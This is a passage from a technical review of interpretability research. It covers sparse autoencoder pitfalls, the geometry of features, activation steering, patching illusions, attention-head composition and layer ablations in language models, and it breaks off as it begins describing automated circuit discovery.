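Unlike ordinary steering, this edit depends on how strongly the feature is already present. Setting t to zero removes the feature. The formula also keeps the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Replacing h with ĥ would lose that part and disturb the model even if the experimenter changed no latent.

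An experimenter could also use the rows of E as readouts to predict side effects, including on concepts nobody thought to test. However, later components may read these concepts differently.

All of this requires the latents to be the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that researchers have hoped for: the set of units is unique, it is complete, and no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The training objective has no term for any of these properties, and it can reward a wrong decomposition.

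### A specific latent that absorbs a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for two features where one implies the other. Let the model write "starts with S" along w₁ and "is the word short" along w₂, with both directions of length 1 and orthogonal. The second feature never occurs without the first. Now consider a family of autoencoders with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

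| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Latent 2 | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. For a word such as "sun", h is w₁, the latents are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is w₁. For "short", h is w₁ + w₂ and the latents are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. But the latents for "short" add up to 2 − δ, so the average sparsity penalty (leaving out λ) is

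p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability of the first alone. If these are 5% and 20%, the penalty falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. Training therefore favours δ = 1, where latent 1 is active for every word that starts with S except "short". The specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

In the proof, the second decoder direction can grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, latent 2 must rise to √2 to compensate. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but only to 0.27.

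Setting latent 1 to zero would remove "starts with S" from "sun" but leave it in "short". Setting latent 2 to zero would remove both features from "short", even if someone editing the model meant to keep one of them.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, absorption appeared, as the proof predicts. When the general feature accompanied the specific one only 95% of the time, the general latent still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

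They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder at layer 3, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Another latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe. Removing this latent changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other. The effect disappeared when the researchers first projected the probe's direction out of the latent, which is good evidence that the latent carried the letter information the model used.

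Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025) later included a version of the metric that also measures cases where the main latents capture only part of the feature.

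### Splitting, merging and dictionary size

A general feature can also split into several latents that together cover it. In another Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". This is less harmful than absorption, because a person can identify both latents and edit them together. An editor who found only one would change only some of the words.

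Merging is the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The larger autoencoder's code is sparser, so training can produce it even if colour and shape are independent in the model. That code has no latent for "blue" alone, so strengthening blue through the "blue square" latent also adds squareness.

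Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by inserting latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Latents whose directions had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the reconstruction, because they added information that the smaller one lacked. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Latents with higher cosines tended to make the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information.

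To test whether latents break down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" from directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

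This shows that the directions overlap in meaningful ways, but the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in them. A model could also have a real feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for science and Germany. The experiments do establish that the latents an autoencoder learns depend on how many the researcher gives it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

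### The effect of the random seed

Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They matched latents one-to-one between the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

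Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Each run might be finding a different part of a very long list of real features. Some latents with no match in another run were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Alternatively, the runs might be dividing the same information in different, equally arbitrary ways. A steering vector taken from one run could be sound under the first explanation, but under the second its direction would depend partly on the seed. The overlap between seeds is not enough to show which explanation is right.

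### What the dictionary leaves out

The part of the activation that an autoencoder fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, may also contain features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of this error a linear function of h can predict. They fitted the function on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

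The squared length of the error was highly predictable, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. The error vector itself was less predictable, with an R² that ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the autoencoder and was often around one half. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Larger autoencoders also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

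The predictable part shrank as the autoencoders got wider, which suggests that it includes features they had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as width increased. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary will never remove it. The researchers also trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. Still, omitting either part worsened next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size.

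Keeping the reconstruction error when editing an activation preserves everything the dictionary missed. But if some of the target concept is in the error, setting the concept's latents to zero will not remove that part.

### Comparisons with random directions

Researchers can judge autoencoders only by indirect tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked whether these tests distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. They trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first froze its decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second froze its encoder in the same way. The third, called soft-frozen, could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting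 direction.

The soft-frozen version came close to full training on every test. One type of autoencoder explained 85% of the variance with full training and 79% when soft-frozen. In another type, a latent's description predicted when it would be active, with 90% accuracy after full training and 88% when soft-frozen.

These near-ties are weaker evidence than they appear. A soft-frozen direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still move the direction well toward the feature.

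The versions with fully frozen parts are a cleaner control, and they did worse on most tests. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance. On the *RAVEL* test of selective edits, fully trained versions scored 72% to 74% in one comparison, and versions with frozen decoder directions scored 57% to 62%. Making no edit scores 50%, so training roughly doubled or tripled the gain. But random directions did as well as trained ones at detecting a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from a single latent. Both reached 70% accuracy in one comparison, against 50% for guessing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

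A latent is therefore weak evidence of a feature in the model, even if it has a convincing description or detects a concept. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not judging sparse autoencoders themselves. They propose that any new type of autoencoder be required to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin.

### Days on a circle and counts on a curve

The units described so far are single directions, but some information may not have that form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A location splits into two features because latitude and longitude can vary independently. A position on a circle can't be split this way because each coordinate limits the other.

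To find such features, the researchers grouped decoder directions that had high cosine similarity to one another, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes that appeared. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, and so did the months. The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the models' answers. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation.

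If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, no single steering vector can move every day to the next. Let v be the step from Monday to Tuesday. Adding v to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday, because the step from Friday to Saturday points in roughly the opposite direction to v. Averaging the seven day-to-day steps doesn't help, because the average is zero. Rotating the activation by a seventh of a turn in the circle's plane would work for every day.

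Evidence is mixed on whether points between two days also mean something, such as a time of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most about 6°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the train time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

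When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the effect on later layers changed in steps, barely shifting near each day and shifting rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. If so, an edit that is too weak would do almost nothing, and a slightly stronger one could switch the day. Their sensitivity measurements suggest this but don't settle it, because the scores of the weekday names account for much of the pattern, and weekdays are already a discrete concept.

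In their results, the preceding text shifted all seven day vectors by roughly the same amount and barely rotated the ring, so the step from Monday to Tuesday is similar in different contexts. Simply adding that step should therefore work as long as the text says Monday.

Curves also appear for quantities with many values. In 2025, Gurnee and co-workers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represented the number of characters written so far in the line as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Each latent covered only a stretch of this curve. Adding a fixed vector can increase the count at one point, but adding the same vector further along would push the activation off the curve, where it may not correspond to any count. Someone editing the activation would have to know the current count and move along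 the curve from there.

### What sparse autoencoders can still do

A group of latents can be useful even when no single latent is the right unit. Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder latents to find a plane for weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, then used it to change the day in the model's answers. This put the target day's score 2.0 points above the original day's on average, compared with 2.6 for a probe trained specifically for the task. When they applied both at layer 6 without retraining, the autoencoder's plane, found without day labels, still gave a lead of 2.3 points, while the probe had no effect. This fits the judgement of Shi and colleagues that features from such methods support useful detection and intervention in particular settings.

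The differences between seeds are also less chaotic than the overlap figures suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable latents because those are active less often. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had convincing descriptions but most of the stability disappeared, so stability is some evidence that a latent reflects structure the model has learned.

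The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but the subspace they spanned in one run closely matched the subspace in another. An artificial example shows how this can happen. When 20 of 100 features shared a single plane, autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run but divided the plane differently each time. For some features, then, editing a subspace might work better than editing a single direction. But in GPT-2 the shared subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole stream's, which is far too large for a selective edit.

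Finally, a model may have features in superposition even if an autoencoder learns a poor dictionary, because the dictionary can miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations built to contain superposition. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. Every autoencoder had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features, since these contribute most to the reconstruction error.

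## Interventions that test how stored information is used and combined

A correct list of a layer's features would not show which of them later components use. Steering may help identify these features. Wehner and colleagues argue that researchers can be more confident they found the right representation when steering it has the expected effect on the output. But an edit might have that effect by changing a value the model then computes with, or it might just push later layers towards the desired answer.

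### A stored value that the model computes with

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a task in which these two possibilities lead to different outputs. A model reads a sequence of moves and tracks a state that changes with every move. In one version, the eight possible states are the elements of the quaternion group (1, i, j, k and their negatives), and each move multiplies the current state from the left. Starting from 1, i followed by j gives j·i = −k, while j followed by i gives i·j = k. The order of the moves affects only the sign, so the model has to follow the sequence to get the sign right.

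Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after each move. They then edited the residual vector at layer 12, at the token where the current sign appears, leaving the visible text unchanged. The edit added the average difference between the current state and the same state with the opposite sign, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace. They call such a subspace a register if later computation reads the edited value and updates it by the rules of the task.

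Suppose the text gives the state as k, and the edit changes the internal value to −k. If the next move is i, the model should write j, because i·(−k) = j. If the next move is j, it should write −i. The same edit should therefore produce a plus sign after one move and a minus sign after the other. Pushing the model towards a fixed answer could not do this.

The model's next sign followed the edited state in 80% of held-out cases, and in 91% in a second version of the task based on the symmetries of a square. The rate was about 2% when the researchers instead edited equally large subspaces chosen at random or at right angles to the register. When they kept the edited state and swapped the upcoming move, the next sign changed accordingly.

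They also tested whether the model was copying an answer that came with the edit. They inserted an activation from another text in which the model was in the desired state but about to write a different sign. In the quaternion version, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the inserted continuation in 20%. The main results also held in Mistral-7B. On Shi and colleagues' scale, this is good evidence for causal deployment because it tests how the edit works, not just whether the output changes.

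The register needed only one of 3,584 dimensions for the full effect in the quaternion version, and two in the other. In the quaternion version, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. The computation that reads the register was more spread out in the other version, where no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the effect and four together accounted for about 69%. Finding the direction that holds a value is therefore little help in predicting how many components use it.

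This is a favourable case because the researchers trained the model to write its state at a known position. A model without that training might store the same information in several places, or never compute it.

### The same answer without the same edit

Shih and colleagues then steered the quaternion model with a function vector. To build one, researchers find the attention heads whose outputs help most when inserted into prompts with mismatched examples. They average those heads' outputs over prompts with correct examples and add the result to the residual stream. In the quaternion model, this steering produced the target next state in 64.3% of held-out cases. From the output alone, it looks like a somewhat weaker version of the register edit.

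The two edits were quite different inside the model. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the function vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the register subspace, and its median cosine similarity with the matching register edit was 0.254. Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering did not work simply by writing directly into the register.

However, the function vector may have worked partly through the register. A random vector would have only about 0.4% (16/3,584) of its energy in the register, so the overlap is far above chance. The function vector edit was also 2.19 times as large as the register edit, so its part along the register edit was about 0.254 × 2.19 = 0.56 times as long as that edit. This may be enough to change the stored sign in some cases. Removing this part and steering with the remainder would test this directly. Shih and colleagues also don't rule out that later layers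 turn the function vector into a register edit, or that the model has another register.

They next tested whether steering recreates an activation that the model produces by itself. They used two language tasks, turning verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each test prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for "cat", and a matching prompt had the correct pairs. If steering restores the model's usual representation of the task, copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt should help, and a function vector no longer than the natural difference between the two activations should help too.

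For comparison, the researchers replaced the final token's activation at the chosen layer and at every later one. This multiplied the odds of the target answer over an alternative by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. The table gives the average effect of other edits, all at a single layer, as a share of this gain in log odds.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
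| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add one of four other vectors of that same length | 17.5% to 66.5% | −31.6% to 8.5% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Direction still mattered in Llama, where other vectors of the same length had little effect. In Qwen, three other vectors worked at least as well as the intended one, including a function vector for a different task. Without testing these other vectors, there would have been no reason to doubt that the intended one represented the past tense.

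The failure of the copied activation is harder to interpret, because later attention heads could still read the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, and the model may not have finished working out the task at the chosen layer. The result shows that this one activation is not sufficient, but the model may still represent the task internally. The study also used one task and one layer per model, with the layer chosen because steering worked well there.

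In a further test, the researchers kept the task but swapped the answer labels. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the same literal label. An experimenter who never swapped the labels could easily mistake such a steering vector for a representation of the correct answer.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

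Doubts about using edits to locate information predate this study. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that the model GPT-J could complete correctly. In their example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

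The researchers also edited the weights of one MLP at a time to make the model state a false answer. Causal tracing barely helped predict which edits would succeed, although edits should work best at the layers it picks out if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

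This editing method averaged above 96% success at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation to explain, so the other experiments are more informative. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and several goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

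They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with edits to activations. They started from a known method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful, which trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads, selects the 16 with the most accurate probes, and adds the difference in means to their outputs. This worked much better than making the same edit at 16 random heads, which seems to show that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

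But an edit at a random head can fail because the vector is poor, not because the head is the wrong place to edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits directly on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The trained edits often worked as well at random heads as at the selected ones, and nearly as well as training that could alter the attention output weights throughout the model. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched that broader training when edited alone, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

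A trained edit can give the model new behavior through almost any head whose output later layers read, so a successful edit is little evidence of what that head did before. Edits to the selected heads still had one advantage, in that they were slightly better at raising the probability of true answers in a multiple-choice test. Wang and Veitch think these heads might have a special role in the model's knowledge but not in the text it generates, though they caution that the evidence is weak.

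### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Researchers have tried to be more precise by patching only one direction within a component. If v has length 1, patching along it replaces an activation h with

h + ((h* − h) · v) v

where h* is the activation from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even if the model does not normally use v. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

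h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Suppose a network stores an input x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds x but doesn't affect the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we then run the network on an input of 1, but replace the hidden vector's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from an input of 3. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3. The patch appears to have fully replaced the stored input, but the third unit still holds the old value. The output changed because the patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second.

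Many changes to an MLP's neuron activity don't affect its output. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect. A method that searches for an effective direction can combine a direction that has no effect with one that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". They trained a direction in the MLP at layer 8 to change the model's information about which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual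 stream kept most of its effect under the same check, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves show part of the difficulty in the small network, where rotating the hidden coordinates can make the supposedly false direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

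The disagreement is more about what to call an illusion than about whether the patches work. Wu and colleagues credit the examples with advancing the field, and one of them, Atticus Geiger, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept its title. Whatever the definition, removing the part of a direction that cannot affect the output is an easy check. If the direction then loses most of its effect, it is poor evidence of how the model normally works. The same mechanism may explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple weight edit, so the edit can change a fact by activating an unused route in a layer that never stored it.

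### Hundreds of directions for writing code

Many different edits to the residual stream can have the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) starts from a vector that made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code when added at layer 8. An optimiser then looked for other vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16, with each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Most of the first 800 or so still made the model write code, although the stream has only 2,048 dimensions.

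All 800 vectors could trigger code through a single direction d, of length 1, that later layers respond to, so the model need not have 800 separate representations of code. The squared cosines between d and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035, with d. Adding one such vector of length 20 would then move the activation by about 0.7 along d. This explanation works if a shift of 0.7 is enough to trigger code.

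Some of the findings fit this explanation. The original vector had length 7, while the new ones had lengths of around 20 and stopped working when shortened to 7. The average of the first 20 vectors also failed to produce code, but averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length gives a vector √20 (about 4.5) times shorter than each of them. When scaled back up, the average did produce code. But the findings would also fit if the model had several separate routes to the same output, or if the new vectors were large, unnatural edits whose effect depended on the nonlinear layers in between.

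Later work has not settled the explanation. Shih and colleagues note more broadly that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not identify a unique representation. Their comparison with natural activation changes suggests a test. If the model uses hundreds of code directions, they should be strongly active when it writes code without steering.

### How one attention head uses the output of another

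Knowing that a component uses a concept still leaves open what it uses it for. An attention head at position i compares a query from its own position with a key from each earlier position j, and then copies values from the positions that match. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the match score and the output are

score = (Qhᵢ) · (Khⱼ),  output = O(w₁Vh₁ + w₂Vh₂ + …)

where Q, K, V and O are the head's matrices and the weights w come from the scores. Suppose an earlier head has added a vector a to the stream. If a is part of hᵢ, it adds (Qa) · (Khⱼ) to the score and changes what the later head looks for. If a is part of hⱼ, it can add (Qhᵢ) · (Ka) and make position j more or less attractive. It also adds wⱼOVa to the output, which changes what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues, who set out this framework in 2021, call these query, key and value composition.

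GPT-2 small uses query composition in the task with Mary and John. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about where the repeated name first appeared. Heads in later layers use this information in their queries, attend to the other name, and copy it to the end of the sentence. Editing the position information can therefore change the model's answer from "Mary" to "John", even though the edit contains neither name.

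Key composition allows a model to continue a repeated phrase. If a text has mentioned the Golden Gate, a head in an earlier layer can mark "Gate" as a token that follows "Golden". When "Golden" appears again, a head in a later layer attends to the position whose key carries that mark and copies "Gate". Changing the mark would stop the later head from attending to the right position, even if "Gate" itself remained intact.

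Value composition can discard part of the information it passes along. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) found an example in a small transformer trained to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. To learn what an activation encodes, they trained a second network to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. The activation encodes what these inputs have in common and lacks any information that varies freely among them.

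In one example, the letter "g" occurred three times. After the first attention layer, inputs with three or four "g"s produced similar activations, so the count was still imprecise. After the MLP, only inputs with three "g"s produced similar activations. The next attention head copied the result to the position where the model writes its answer. At that point, inputs with three "c"s or "m"s also produced similar activations, which means the head had passed on the count and largely dropped the letter.

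Patching confirmed this account. Replacing either head's output with its output from a string with a different count produced the whole change in the answer, and replacing both heads' outputs added almost nothing more. A probe for the letter would succeed at one position and do much worse at the next, although the same computation produces the count at both. It is much harder to explain a large model in this much detail, where many heads write to the same stream.

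### Which layers depend on earlier ones

A coarser method is to remove an entire layer and see what happens to the others. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and compared what each later layer added to the stream with what it normally adds:

change = ‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

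where Δ is the layer's usual contribution and Δ′ its contribution after the skip. A value of zero means that the later layer did not depend on the skipped one.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model affected later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. The late layers still mattered for the prediction, and they conclude that these layers mostly refine the choice of the next token, largely independently of one another. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top.

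If this holds for steering too, an edit in an early layer can spread through many later computations and tokens, while the same edit in a late layer should mainly affect the next word. But skipping a layer removes everything it writes, so we can't tell from the size of the change which concept was responsible.

The researchers also found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems, either for questions with more steps or for more difficult mathematics. If a model solved a question in steps, later steps should take place in later layers, because each needs the result of the previous one. The layers of a deep Qwen model also did not seem to add new kinds of computation. Linear maps from a shallower model worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

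In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish attention heads that combine information from those that preserve it. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every generated token and measured how well the lengths for each pair of heads predict that pair's lengths at the next token. The preservation score measures information that each head provides by itself, at both the current token and the next. The composition score measures information available only from both heads together, just as you need to see two coins to know whether they match.

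Heads with high composition scores were concentrated in the middle layers, and heads with high preservation scores in the outer ones. To test what the middle layers represent, the researchers used patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which have the same structure but share no words. A probe trained to recognise the structure with one set of words transferred best to the other set in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to recover.

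Removing heads in order of their scores also supported the distinction between composing and preserving heads. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the composing heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the preserving heads first. The scores therefore identify heads that matter for reasoning. They are weaker evidence that those heads combine concepts, because the length of an output does not measure its content, and two heads could vary together without either reading what the other wrote. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show which algorithm these heads carry out.

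### A concept at several depths

Most steering experiments choose the layer where a concept is easiest to detect. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, instead followed seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, through all the layers of 35 models. At each layer, Henry measured the distance between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts and divided it by the typical spread within the sets. A high value means the concept is clearly separated from its opposite.

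This separation often rose and fell more than once across the layers. Dividing the layers at the low points gave an average of 2.20 regions per concept-model pair. Where a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine between its directions at the two peaks was 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A steering vector from one peak may therefore work poorly at the other. The data do not show whether the model has two representations or gradually rotates one.

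The number of regions also depends on how small a rise counts as a peak. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum separation increased the number of regions from seven to ten. Of Henry's seven predictions, three failed and none received clear support at this scale. Shallow peaks were no closer than deep ones to the embeddings of related words, and the order in which concepts appeared was not consistent across models, which reverses a claim in the first version of the paper.

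One failed prediction was that removing a concept would work best in the middle of a region where it forms. In older model families such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the concept's direction persisted through the later layers, and removing it worked about equally well at any of them. This result concerns the separation between activations, and Henry does not claim that behaviour would respond the same way.

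### When later components make up for a removal

A concept that appears at several depths or positions can remain after an edit at one of them. Suppose an experimenter projects "French" out of the last token's activation at layer 10, and the model still continues in French. Later heads can copy the information again from earlier tokens, which the edit did not change, so the result doesn't show that the model did not use the removed information. Similarly, the copied activation in Shih and colleagues' language tasks may have failed because later layers replaced the inserted information with information from the shuffled examples.

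Removing one component can also change how others behave. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and co-workers, who found that later components can be inactive in a normal run and take over when an earlier one is missing. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the correct answer, head B adds nothing, and the rest of the model adds 1. If B adds 1.5 once A is removed, the score falls only from 3 to 2.5, so an experimenter would measure an effect of 0.5 for a head that normally contributes 2.

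A similar error occurs if a later component partly cancels what A writes. If A adds 2 to the score and the later component always subtracts half of that, removing A also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such cancellation in Llama 3.1 70B, where many layers before the midpoint wrote vectors that pointed partly against the existing stream. They caution that this is hard to interpret when features overlap. Normalisation can also help compensate for a removal, because removing a large vector strengthens everything that remains.

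A small effect after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a component or concept. Removing the concept at every layer and token leaves fewer ways to recover it, but is also more likely to damage other concepts. In the example with a backup head, the experimenter can instead remove A's output while holding later components at their original values. B then stays at zero, and the score falls by the full 2. The difference between this drop and the earlier drop of 0.5 is the amount of compensation. Measuring it requires controlling what each component receives from the others, so researchers patch individual connections.

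## Automated circuit discovery: what Conmy et al. did and found

By 2023, researchers had traced a handful of circuits in small language models by patching connections by hand, each of which took a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the procedure these projects shared and automated its most laborious step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests a model's connections one by one and deletes those that have little effect on a chosen behaviour. Faster methods soon followed, but most of them keep this paper's formulation of the problem.

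### Three steps towards a circuit

Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a metric for how well the model performs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 32. Their metric was the total probability of the two-digit endings above 32 minus that of the others. It averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

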